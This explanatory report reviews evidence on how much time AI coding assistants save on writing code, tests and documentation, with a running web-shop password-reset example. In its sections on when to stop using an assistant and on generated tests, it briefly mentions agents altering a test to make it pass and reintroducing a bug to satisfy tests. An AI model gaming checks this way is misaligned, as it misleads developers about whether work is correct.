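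METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. It calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The developers and tasks missing from the trial seem to be a minority, which limits the error, but the missing developers include the keenest users of AI.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, made a rough attempt to fill the gap using METR's published data. TFD estimated a saving of 6 percent across all the developers in the trial. The estimate rose to 20 percent when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. TFD deliberately chose values that lean high, so the 20 percent figure is better read as an illustration of how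 selection could affect the result than as an estimate of the true saving.

### A trial in which everyone has AI

One way to get round the reluctance is to let every participant use AI and vary the model instead. METR tried this in a pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants all had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on new data. Because there was only one task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best.

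People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. That is a big difference between two models released in the same year. But the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand, because it had no group without AI. Fable 5 would have saved 45 percent if Opus 4.6 had saved no time on this task, and more than 70 percent if Opus 4.6 had halved the time.

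The ratio also depends on how quickly the Opus group improved towards the end. If it had nearly reached its final result after six hours, for example, it would be fairer to compare 4.4 hours with six, and the advantage would fall to about 1.4 times. A script's running time is also easy to measure, so an agent can try one change after another and keep those that help, but much of the web shop's work has no such number to aim for.

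A study of everyday work found much less difference between models. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and Claude Code users who had relied on it had to use an older model, usually Opus 4.8, until access returned about two and a half weeks later. Yining Hua of Harvard treated this as an accidental experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, the rate at which these developers got work merged barely changed.

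The two results may be compatible. Hua's comparison involved a later version of Opus, which may have been closer to Fable 5. Merged pull requests are also a count of output, with the weaknesses described above. A developer who loses the better model might spend longer on each change, or choose easier ones, and still merge as many in two and a half weeks. If colleagues can review only so many changes a week, a faster model might not increase the count. According to the same summary, starting to use a coding agent raised the number of merged pull requests far more than switching to a better model did. That comparison was observational, however, and developers who adopt agents may differ from those who don't.

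### What a reported saving can be used for

Developers who misjudge the size of a saving this badly might also misjudge which tasks AI helps with most, and the survey rankings in the previous section would then be of little use. METR's trials allow a partial check because developers forecast the saving on each task before the coin flip.

In the first trial, developers made forecasts that were much too high, but they ranked the tasks in roughly the right order. The more time they expected to save on a task, the smaller the slowdown was. AI didn't slow them down at all on the top third of tasks by forecast savings, where they expected it to cut the time by at least 33 percent.

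TFD found a similar pattern in the second trial. AI reduced the time by 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the rest. This evidence is weaker because TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimenting and didn't calculate confidence intervals. The threshold also favours long tasks, since nobody can expect to save an hour on a task that takes 40 minutes without AI. The difference may partly be because AI helps more with longer tasks, whatever developers predict.

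Both checks compare one programming task with another, so they give some support to the survey finding that AI saves more time on boilerplate than on debugging. They give hardly any support to the finding that it saves more time on coding than on planning, because testing that would require timing planning work as well.

A ranking of tasks by reported savings can also be wrong if developers overstate the savings more for some tasks than for others. If they add about 30 percentage points to every saving, the order stays the same. But if AI makes documentation much less tedious and only slightly quicker, developers might overstate the saving on documentation by a lot and the saving on debugging by very little. The actual savings on the two tasks could then be closer together than the surveys suggest.

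It's reasonable to use reported savings to decide where to try an assistant first, at least among coding tasks. The reported number of hours is much less reliable. In the first METR trial, developers reported a saving when the assistant had slowed them down, and their estimate was off by 39 percentage points. Subtracting 39 points from other survey results wouldn't reliably correct them, because the error may be quite different with newer tools and other work. If the web shop's developers each report saving three hours a week, their manager can ask which tasks the hours came from and time some of those tasks. It would be premature to promise customers an earlier release based on those reports.

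## Writing code, from boilerplate to complex changes

An assistant can generate the web shop's password reset form in seconds, and the code that logs a thief out after a reset almost as quickly. Developers report saving much more time on boilerplate like the form because complex changes need more work before and after the code is generated.

### Why boilerplate is quick

The developer can specify the reset form in a sentence or two, because most of its details are conventional. The model's training data contains countless similar forms, and the developer can tell the assistant to imitate the shop's own sign-up form. The developer checks the result by opening the page and typing in an address. If it looks wrong, they can delete it and ask again, which takes a few minutes.

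The code that checks the reset link is harder on nearly all these counts. Someone has to decide what happens when a customer requests two links and clicks the older one, and writing such rules down precisely can take almost as long as writing the code. Other shops' reset code is a precedent, but it may differ in the detail that matters here. Running the code shows that a valid link works, but the developer has to think of less obvious cases and test them separately, such as whether an attacker could use one link twice in the same instant.

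In a large codebase, the closest examples to copy are in the project itself, and some of them are bad. Everyone on the team might know not to copy an old function for sending email, for example, but they have to tell the assistant. Robbes and colleagues describe a study by Kumar and colleagues of 19 developers using Cursor, in which the agent's lack of such unwritten knowledge was the main barrier to success, and supplying it helped. Some teams therefore write it into guidance files, which the agent's software automatically adds to the model's input, so developers don't have to explain it again for each task.

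Changes that span many files are the hardest to check and redo. For example, to log a thief out of a customer's account, an online shop has to end every open session, including any on the website, in the mobile app and in the support desk's tool. Each edit can look correct while the mistake is in a file the assistant never opened, so the developer also has to read code outside the change. If the mistake is found a week later, other code may already depend on it.

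Coding assistants can still suit difficult code when the result is easy to check. If a tricky pricing formula comes with a hundred worked examples, an agent can keep trying until it gets every example right. A one-sentence legal notice on the checkout page is easier to write, but the developer may need a lawyer to check it.

### Early trials that timed the work

The best-known early trial used a task that was very easy to specify and check. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a toy web server, a program that answers requests for web pages. The server only had to read a request as text and return the right response, without using a network, and the programmers could see the twelve automatic tests it had to pass. The researchers randomly chose who got Copilot and paid more for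 faster work, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Participants who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 56 percent. The confidence interval runs from 21 to 89 percent, so the exact figure is very uncertain. The averages exclude about a quarter of the participants, who never finished. The researchers didn't examine code quality, and three of the four worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

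These programmers underestimated the gain. They thought Copilot had made them 35 percent more productive, but cutting the time from 161 to 71 minutes means working more than twice as fast. Developers in METR's trial made the opposite error, believing in a saving that didn't exist. Programmers who hadn't used Copilot also guessed 35 percent on average, after watching a one-minute video about it. The users' estimates may have come more from a general impression of the tool than from their own experience of the task.

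Google's researchers adapted the same task to be closer to their colleagues' normal work. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines. The engineers, who didn't know the code beforehand, had to turn it into a service that records messages from a made-up product, update the tests and get everything to pass. Half of them worked with three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new place, and one that edits code on request.

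The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, such as seniority and hours of coding per day, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21 percent. The confidence interval runs from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more, so it narrowly includes no effect.

The saving may have shrunk partly because the task became more realistic, but Paradis and colleagues think the people mattered more, since the freelancers probably varied much more in skill than Google's engineers. The tools also differed. The two confidence intervals overlap between 21 and 40 percent, so we can't be sure that the true effects differed. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) cites another early result, from a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, in which tasks took 42 percent less time, a figure between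 the other two savings.

*A coding boost from AI*, the consultancy McKinsey's summary of a June 2023 article, reports that generative AI cut the time for documentation by 45 to 50 percent, for writing new code by 35 to 45 percent, and for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) by 20 to 30 percent. On highly complex tasks, the saving was less than 10 percent.

This order fits the explanation above, but the sample was small. *Vibe Coding* describes the study as a crossover experiment on just over forty of McKinsey's own developers, in which the same people worked both with and without the tool. With so few people, the small gap between documentation and new code could easily be chance. The gap between new code and complex tasks is much larger, but "high complexity" is a level of difficulty, while the other three categories are types of task. A complicated refactoring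 could belong in two categories, so the chart doesn't show, for example, how much time AI saves on difficult new code compared with easy new code.

### An early trial that counted pull requests

The largest early experiments measured how many pull requests each developer completed per week, not how long tasks took. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed these trials, which ran at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer between September 2022 and December 2023. The companies gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to Copilot earlier than others.

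At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of developers with access to Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached about 43 percent only after two reminders five months later. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on developers who started using Copilot because they had access, rather than on everyone who could have used it. Among the 4,867 developers across all three companies, those who used Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests.

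That number is less certain than the sample size suggests. The standard error of 10 points implies a range of about 6 to 46 percent. The estimates were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42 percent of the participants. Including a rough estimate from that experiment lowers the overall figure to 21 percent.

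If developers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, 26 percent more pull requests would mean about 21 percent less time on each. This matches Google's estimate, but the match means little because both figures are very uncertain and the developers' weeks also included meetings and other work.

| Trial | Work | Recorded | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One toy web server | Time | 56% less (21% to 89% less) |
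| McKinsey | Several kinds of task | Time | Under 10% to 50% less, depending on the task |
| Paradis and colleagues | One ten-file change | Time | 21% less (40% less to 3% more) |
| Cui and colleagues | Everyday work | Pull requests per week | 26% more (6% to 46% more) |

All four are now history. They tested autocomplete and other early tools, which left the developer to assemble the code.

### What replaces the typing

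Even autocomplete changed how developers spend their time. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers working on short tasks with Copilot. Straight afterwards, the programmers watched their recordings and labelled what they had been doing in each short segment. As mentioned earlier, the study found that they spent 22 percent of the time checking suggestions and 14 percent writing new code.

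Developers spent only 4 percent of the average session waiting for suggestions, but Copilot-related work took 51.5 percent in total. This included writing prompts, checking and editing suggestions, and returning to ones they had accepted without a proper look. In a typical session of about 12 minutes, they spent roughly six minutes on Copilot, nearly three of them checking suggestions. They spent less than two minutes writing new code.

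The true share for checking may be higher, because each segment could have only one label. If a programmer studied a suggestion and then typed something, the whole segment counted as typing.

Programmers often accepted a suggestion before checking it. They later edited 53 percent of these suggestions, compared with 18 percent of those they had checked first. They sometimes delayed checking deliberately, because Copilot often suggested code one line at a time and a line may make sense only once the next few have appeared. Counting accepted suggestions therefore overstates how much finished code the assistant supplied.

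The study had no group without Copilot, so it can't show whether the checking was worthwhile. Sometimes it apparently wasn't. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment in which 24 participants clearly preferred working with Copilot but did not finish measurably faster.

Developers have to check more code at once with an agent than with autocomplete. Autocomplete interrupts them every few seconds with a line or two, while an agent may return after ten minutes with changes to eight files. Developers type even less with an agent, but then have to understand a whole solution they didn't work out themselves.

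### How much faster agents are

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website within 50 minutes. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the student's code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so students with the chatbot had to write most of the code themselves.

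The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, which is a large difference. Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, using only the chatbot. The agent group had better code to start from, yet they were no quicker and not much more accurate. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent group did worse.

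The first result is probably weak evidence of how fast professionals are with the best agents of late 2026, because the participants were students and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. The second matters for anyone who has to maintain code an agent wrote. If the web shop's developer lets an agent write the reset code in ten minutes but then needs an afternoon to understand it when customers complain, that afternoon counts against the time saved. The comparison doesn't show how the students would have done if they could have used the agent for the new features too, as most developers would.

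METR's trials remain the main timed comparisons between working with agents and working without AI on real projects. They found a slowdown with the tools of early 2025 and unreliable signs of a speedup later that year. One problem with the later trial was that some developers told METR (2026) that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If a developer uses some of the time saved to write better tests, the recorded saving is smaller than the real one.

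Other studies of agents measure output. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies that used Cursor's agent. According to a summary by Plushcap, they merged 39 percent more pull requests after the agent was introduced. If hours worked and the size of pull requests stayed the same, each pull request would have taken 28 percent less time. But agents could change either, and the companies weren't randomly assigned to get the agent.

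Demirer and colleagues compared all three generations of assistant with the same method, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to about 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The researchers carefully matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, but developers were not randomly assigned to tools.

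Their autocomplete result allows a rough check of the method, because Cui and colleagues' randomised experiments also counted commits and found an increase of only 14 percent. That figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 10 points, and the two studies covered different developers. Still, the matched comparison may make the tools look more effective than they are, perhaps because people tend to adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. The estimates for agents could be too high for the same reason. This bias is less likely to explain the large step from autocomplete to interactive agents, since it probably affects both estimates.

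### Whether complex work has caught up

McKinsey's figures suggested a gap of at least 25 percentage points in time saved between writing ordinary new code and highly complex tasks in 2023. Agents have become much more reliable since then, and reliability helps complex work most. In an invented example, better models cut the chance of failure by 60 percent for both kinds of work. The boilerplate task uses the figures for the reset form in the first section. The complex change takes 70 minutes to specify, wait for and check, and if the attempt fails, the developer needs the full three hours to do it by hand.

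| | Boilerplate | Complex change |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 min | 180 min |
| With the older model | 17 min (10% fail) | 160 min (50% fail) |
| With the newer model | 15 min (4% fail) | 106 min (20% fail) |
| Saving, older to newer | 58% to 62% | 11% to 41% |

The time saved on the complex change almost quadruples and is now three times the saving on the boilerplate, in minutes. The boilerplate saving barely grows because few attempts failed to begin with.

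The OpenAI estimates described earlier are consistent with this. Agents' success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours but nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. Long tasks aren't always complex, but they usually involve more decisions that can go wrong.

Developers are also giving agents harder work. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, reports on a study that Cursor, the company behind the editor, carried out with Sarkar at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Low-complexity requests rose by 22 percent and high-complexity requests by 68 percent. Most of the growth in complex requests came in the last six weeks, after two much stronger models had come out. Requests about architecture, the overall structure of the software, grew by 52 percent, and those about the appearance of pages by only 15 percent.

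More use doesn't prove that developers save time, and nobody seems to have compared the time that late-2026 agents save on routine and complex work. The gap between the two has probably narrowed, mainly for complex work that comes with good tests. It has probably narrowed less where the developer has to judge the result, because a better model doesn't make the developer read faster.

### Experience and familiarity with the code

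Less experienced developers seemed to gain more from autocomplete. Peng and colleagues found this among the freelancers they studied, although the result was borderline. Cui and colleagues found it at Microsoft, where newer hires were also more likely to try Copilot (82 percent did, compared with 72 percent of longer-serving developers). An obvious explanation is that a good suggestion saves junior developers from looking up things that senior developers already know.

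Google's trial provides little evidence that senior engineers benefit more from AI, although Paradis and colleagues suggest they may, and the trial is sometimes cited for that view. Senior engineers were faster in general, but the difference between how much AI helped them and how much it helped other engineers was well within what chance would produce.

Experience may be more of an advantage with agents, because they leave the planning and judging to the developer. According to Plushcap's summary of Sarkar's study, experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code, by about 6 percent for each standard deviation of experience. LeadDev reports that nearly two in three conversations with the agent began with a request for code, but that experienced developers were more likely to start by asking for a plan or an explanation. Acceptance rate doesn't measure time saved, and a higher rate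 could mean that experienced developers ask for better-defined changes or that they check the code less.

An agent can hide a lack of skill. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who knew more about web development built better websites when using a chatbot. With an agent, nearly all the students did well, but those who knew more still understood their code better. A manager couldn't have told from the finished websites alone who would be able to repair them.

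A developer can be experienced without knowing a particular codebase. METR's developers were experienced and knew their codebases well, and AI slowed them down most on the kinds of task they knew best. Google's engineers were professionals working on unfamiliar code, and they probably saved time. Experienced developers who have just joined a project may therefore gain the most from an agent, since they would need a long time to find their way around the code by hand but can recognise a bad solution. No trial has tested this directly.

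### Choosing how to work, and when to stop

The properties that make boilerplate quick to write also help developers choose a tool. The table gives a rule of thumb, with examples from the web shop.

| Way of working | What speaks for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The developer knows what comes next and only has to type it | The remaining fields of the reset form |
| Interactive agent | The work has several steps, and an early mistake would spoil the later ones | Ending all open sessions after a reset |
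| Autonomous agent | A short description covers the whole task, and tests can catch most mistakes | The same small update in forty files |
| By hand | Explaining takes longer than doing, or the developer must understand every line | The few lines that compare the reset codes |

Research on how people use the tools broadly supports this. Barke and colleagues, cited by Robbes and colleagues, found that developers with a clear goal preferred short suggestions they could check quickly, while those still exploring wanted longer ones as a starting point. The SAP developers described earlier preferred autocomplete for small, simple changes and chat when the assistant had to consider more of the code.

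Brandebusemeyer and colleagues also found that the SAP developers finished tasks faster with either autocomplete or chat than without Copilot, but not when they used both on the same task. The benefit also disappeared when they prompted very frequently. Switching between autocomplete and chat may slow developers down, but these developers chose how to work, so they may have used both and prompted more on the tasks that were going badly.

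It helps to divide larger tasks. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers who handed the agent a whole task succeeded less often than those who gave it one part at a time. For the open sessions, the developer could first ask for a list of every place where the shop creates a session, check it, and only then ask for the changes. A missing entry is much easier to spot in a list of six places than in a finished change to eight files.

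If the developer will have to maintain the code, it may be worth spending some of the saved time understanding it. In an Anthropic trial described by ITPro, participants who worked through the generated code or asked for explanations took longer but understood more. Among the students Balepur and colleagues studied, those who pasted in the instructions and accepted edits automatically understood their code least. Understanding matters less for a script that the developer will run once and delete.

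It's hard to know when to give up on an assistant, because the next attempt might work. Suppose the developer could finish the task by hand in an hour, and another attempt with the assistant would take 15 minutes of explaining and checking. The attempt takes 15 minutes whether or not it works and saves 60 if it does, so it's worth making only if the chance of success is better than one in four. Time already spent on earlier attempts shouldn't count, because the developer can't get it back.

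That chance has probably fallen below one in four if an error comes back after the agent has supposedly fixed it, or if each correction breaks something else. It's also time to take over when the developer is dictating the code almost line by line. Checking will probably take longer than planned if the change touches files unrelated to the task, the agent has altered a test to make it pass, or the developer can't explain why the solution works.

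Since the developers in METR's study didn't notice that AI was slowing them down, it makes sense to set a limit before starting, such as two failed attempts or half the time the task would take by hand. A developer who reaches the limit and takes the task back can keep the form and the database table that the agent got right, and write the twenty difficult lines themselves.

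## Writing tests and documentation

Tests and documentation seem ideal for an assistant because they follow fixed patterns, the code they check or describe usually exists already, and few developers enjoy writing them. When Brandebusemeyer and colleagues asked the SAP developers what they most wanted AI to help with, generating tests came first.

Mistakes are harder to notice here than in the reset form, though. A test that checks for the wrong result can pass like any other, and a wrong comment may do no harm until someone relies on it a year later.

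### From a behaviour to a finished test

The work starts with choosing a behaviour, such as "a reset link stops working after 30 minutes". This matters more than the number of tests. Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, compared ten students who used a general assistant such as ChatGPT with eight who used an AI tutor that suggested what to test but wrote no tests. The students with the general assistant produced more tests, but on most measures the quality was comparable. In one of the two tasks, the tutor's users covered about as many requirements with significantly fewer tests. (Both groups had AI, so the study doesn't show how either compares with working by hand.)

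Next, the assistant turns the behaviour into cases, each with an input and an expected result. For the reset link, these could be a link that is 10 minutes old, one exactly 30 minutes old and one already used. Assistants are good at suggesting unusual cases. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared about 180,000 test files written by agents with 25,000 written by people. The agents' tests scored 0.62 for the variety of their edge cases, against 0.32 for people's. But about 12 percent of the agents' assertions, the lines that state the expected result, were ambiguous or impossible to classify, compared with 1.5 percent of people's. These figures come from analysing the text of the tests without running them, so they don't show which tests catch more bugs.

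The developer or the agent then runs the tests. Two years ago, many attempts failed at this step. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) found that for 87 percent of the defects in its experiment, the models didn't produce a single valid test, mainly because the code didn't compile. Agents can now read the error message and try again. In *Automated Software Test Generation at Industry Scale Using a Multi-Agent Architecture* (Rastenis, Chou and colleagues, 2026), several tools wrote tests for nine pieces of code at Uber. An early version of Cursor's agent reached a median coverage of 41 percent after an hour, and a later version reached 97 percent within 15 minutes.

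Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. Low coverage shows where tests are missing, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests check anything, because a test that calls a function and ignores the result still counts as covering it.

The last step is to check that the tests fail when the code is wrong. In mutation testing, a tool puts small faults into the code, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they would miss that fault in real use too. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, ACH, that generates faults no existing test catches and then writes tests to catch them. ACH produced 571 tests, and Meta would have discarded 277 of them if it had kept only tests that raised line coverage.

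### A test that confirms a bug

Even a test that passes all these checks can be wrong. The web shop's team agreed that a reset link should stop working after 30 minutes. The developer has to convert this to seconds and multiplies by 60 once too often:

`link_works = age_in_seconds < 30 * 60 * 60`

Links now work for 30 hours. The developer asks an assistant to write tests for this code, and the assistant works out the expected results from the code itself.

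| Age of the link | Expected result in the generated test | What the team agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Works | Works |
| 29 hours 59 minutes | Works | Rejected |
| 30 hours | Rejected | Rejected |

All three tests pass, and coverage is 100 percent. They also do well in mutation testing. If a tool changes "less than" to "less than or equal to", the third test fails, as it should. If the tool removes one of the 60s, the second test fails, even though removing it would fix the bug. When a developer fixes the bug, the failing test will make the correct code look broken, and an agent told to make every test pass might put the bug back.

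A good model might flag 30 hours as a strange limit, but it can't determine what the team agreed unless someone includes the issue in the prompt. The most reliable remedy is for a person to supply a few expected results before anyone looks at the code. Here, one line saying that a 31-minute-old link must not work would be enough.

Some automatic tools can't find this kind of bug. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda et al., 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, an early system that extended existing tests. It kept a new test only if it compiled, passed five times in a row and added coverage. The tool had no way to tell whether a failing test had found a bug or was itself wrong, so it discarded every test that failed, and would have discarded a correct test for the 31-minute link. Tests like those it kept are still useful as regression tests, which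 warn developers when a later change alters the code's current behavior.

It's much easier to get a test's expected result right just after fixing a bug. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) points out that the developer can then give the model both the bug report and the fix.

### Time saved, tests kept and faults found

Early estimates of the time saved were moderate. *Transforming Software Development* (2024) put Copilot's saving at 30 to 35 percent for unit tests. Copilot struggled when a test needed mocks, such as a fake mail server, to stand in for other parts of the system.

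*Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues, 2025) is more informative because it also measured how many bugs the tests found. The researchers gave master's students, most of whom also worked part-time in software or related fields, 60 minutes to test a Java library with planted bugs. They compared the 30 students who used AI with 48 people who had done the same exercise by hand for a study published in 2012.

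| Average per person in 60 minutes | With AI | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Code branches covered | 26% | 16% |
| Bugs found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| False alarms | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The AI group produced more than twice as many tests as the manual group and found about 75 percent more bugs. At a steady pace, it would have matched the manual group's 3.7 bugs in about 34 minutes, with roughly as many false alarms. That would be a time saving of 43 percent, but the study did not measure it directly because everyone worked for the full hour.

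Part of the difference may not be due to AI. Programming tools and teaching have changed since 2012, and students in the newer study could withhold their results, which three of the 34 did. If those three did badly, the AI group's average is too high.

The students also avoided the problem in the previous example because they had the library's documentation but not its source code. Neither they nor their assistants could copy a planted bug into the expected results. A developer who pastes in the code and asks for tests might find fewer bugs.

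Companies that use test generators mostly report how many of the generated tests their engineers keep. These figures depend heavily on which tests the engineers see.

| Tool | Period | Share kept | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM (Meta) | Late 2023 | 73% | Tests that passed repeatedly and added coverage |
| ACH (Meta) | Late 2024 | 73% | Tests that caught a fault no existing test caught |
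| AutoCover (Uber) | August and September 2025 | 44% | Passing tests in the editor that covered something new |
| NL2Test (a large internet company) | March to December 2025 | 85% | All generated tests |

In a separate evaluation of TestGen-LLM, only 25 percent of the generated tests increased coverage. If engineers had accepted 73 percent of those, they would have kept about 18 of every 100 generated tests. At Uber, the share of attempts that produced a usable test ranged from about 20 percent for Java to 80 percent for Python. Failed attempts use computing time, but they take little of developers' time if the tool discards them before anyone reads them.

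Keeping a test doesn't prove it's valuable either. ACH was supposed to protect users' privacy, but engineers judged only 36 percent of its tests relevant to privacy and accepted about twice that share. According to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), engineers were more likely to accept an irrelevant test if it raised coverage. Many companies set coverage targets, and such a test helps meet them even if it never finds a bug.

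Of the four tools, only NL2Test comes with an estimate of hours saved. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it writes tests that involve several services. An engineer describes a scenario in ordinary language and records the network traffic while carrying it out. The tool then picks out the relevant requests and adds checks on the replies, which takes about four and a half minutes on average. Several teams reported that the tests exposed real bugs after deployment.

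The company estimates that NL2Test saves about 30 person-days every two weeks. Over the nine months, that would be a little under two hours for each test the engineers adopted. This is plausible, given that one team said it used to spend three hours automating the tests for a single endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) and now spends one hour on several. But the estimate assumes that someone would otherwise have written the same tests by hand.

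### Why the testing phase shrinks less

Writing unit tests is only part of testing, and the rest is harder to hand over to an assistant. If testing a password reset feature takes ten hours, three of them spent writing unit tests, an assistant that halves those three hours shortens testing by only 15 percent.

Some of it is preparing a place to run the tests. A unit test for the reset link needs only the link's age. To test the whole reset, the team needs a copy of the shop with a working database, a customer account and a mailbox that the test can read. You and colleagues' results show how much such conditions matter. In two of the company's business lines, engineers adopted only 56 and 50 percent of the generated tests, because the content changed in real time and the tool couldn't write precise checks for it. In two others, which relied on unusual protocols or delayed replies, engineers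 adopted 31 percent and none.

Flaky tests, which sometimes fail although nothing has changed, take up more of the time. A test might fail because a mail server was slow, for example, and someone has to look into each failure before deciding to ignore it. If each test fails this way once in 1,000 runs, a suite of 100 tests raises a false alarm in about 10 percent of runs, and a suite of 500 in about 39 percent. A team that uses an assistant to write five times as many tests could therefore spend much more time investigating false alarms. Running each new test five times, as TestGen-LLM did, removes only the tests that fail most often. A test that fails half the time has a 3 percent chance of passing all five runs, but one that fails once in 100 runs has a 95 percent chance.

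Agents' tests may also be less reliable than people's from the start. *Beyond Test Presence* gave agents' tests a flakiness score of 0.41, compared with 0.30 for people's. This score also comes from reading the tests rather than running them, so it measures warning signs, not actual failures.

An assistant can help prepare for acceptance testing, in which the people who need the software decide whether to accept it before release. *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a tool generated acceptance test scripts in an average of 259 seconds per issue, while practitioners estimated that writing them by hand would take a full day. The manual work was not timed, and the 259 seconds cover only the tool's running time, not the time a person needs to read the scripts. Even a perfect script can only check what someone thought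 to ask for, so the web shop's support staff might still find a problem the scripts don't cover when they try the reset, such as an email that looks like a scam.

Deciding what counts as correct behaviour is the hardest part to shorten. Anyone can tell that a crash is a mistake, but if a change to the shop's code makes links expire after 20 minutes instead of 30, only someone who knows what the team wanted can say whether that's a bug.

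In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write tests that passed on the old version of the code and failed on a proposed change. Such a test shows that the change altered the software's behaviour, but not whether the alteration was intended. After filtering out likely false alarms, the researchers put that question to 41 engineers. They found no confirmed bug in 33 cases and a bug in the other eight, four of which would have caused serious failures.

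That was worth the engineers' time, because they needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. If each took five minutes, the 33 unconfirmed alarms took less than three hours in total. Automatic filters cut the human reviewing of the models' thousands of tests by about 70 percent, but people still had to do the rest. The only way to find out whether a difference was a bug was to ask the engineer who had made the change.

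### What the code does and why it does it

Assistants have a similar limit when writing documentation. They can often work out what code does by reading it, but the reasons behind the code may not be written down anywhere.

Suppose the web shop's developer fixes the mail filter bug so that only saving a new password, not opening the link, uses up the reset code. An assistant can describe that behaviour correctly in seconds, but it can't tell from the code that a mail filter was the reason for the change. If the developer asks for an explanation, the assistant might answer that customers can now reload the page, which is true and sounds convincing. A year later, someone who doesn't need page reloads might simplify the code and bring the bug back.

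The assistant can record the real reason for a fix if it has access to the customer's complaint or the discussion in the pull request. Otherwise the developer has to type it. Writing "some mail filters open every link" takes ten seconds on the day of the fix, while finding it out again later could take another afternoon in the logs.

*Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) tested how quickly people understood code with comments that a model had generated from different kinds of background information. They understood the code faster when the model had received design documents, which can contain information that isn't in the code. They took longer when it had received syntax trees, which are formal outlines of the code's structure and only repeat what is already there.

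### Time, accuracy and benefit to readers

Developers seem to save more time writing documentation than writing tests. *Transforming Software Development* reported that Copilot saved just over 50 percent of the time on comments and reference documentation, close to McKinsey's 45 to 50 percent. Both figures come from early tools. In Brandebusemeyer and colleagues' study, the SAP developers also wrote documentation and unit tests in timed sessions, but the time results combine these with four other kinds of task. Participants were significantly less likely to complete the documentation and testing tasks than the coding ones.

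The quality of the documentation depends partly on the prompt. In *Can Developers Prompt?* (Kruse, Puhlfürß and Maalej, 2024), 20 professionals and 30 students generated documentation for two Python functions, some with their own prompts and others with a prepared prompt that included examples. Students in particular found the results of improvised prompts less readable, less concise and less helpful. Some professionals got better results just by including the word "docstring", Python's name for the description at the top of a function. A team can avoid much of this problem by writing one good prompt and sharing it.

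Generated comments can also help people who read the code. *COMCAT* (2024) describes a tool that predicts what kind of comment a piece of code needs and then has a language model write it. In a trial with 30 developers, the comments improved performance on comprehension tasks for 87 percent of them, by an average of 12 percent. That average seems to leave out the other 13 percent of developers, so the benefit for the whole group was probably smaller. In another trial, the comments were at least as accurate and readable as human-written ones in 80 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the comparison.

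In the experiment with design documents, comments written by OpenAI's o3 model also significantly reduced the time people needed to fix bugs. The effect was weaker when people added new features. According to the paper, the uncommented code gave no information about the bug, so the comments may have pointed towards it more directly than everyday comments would. The benefit in normal work could therefore be smaller.

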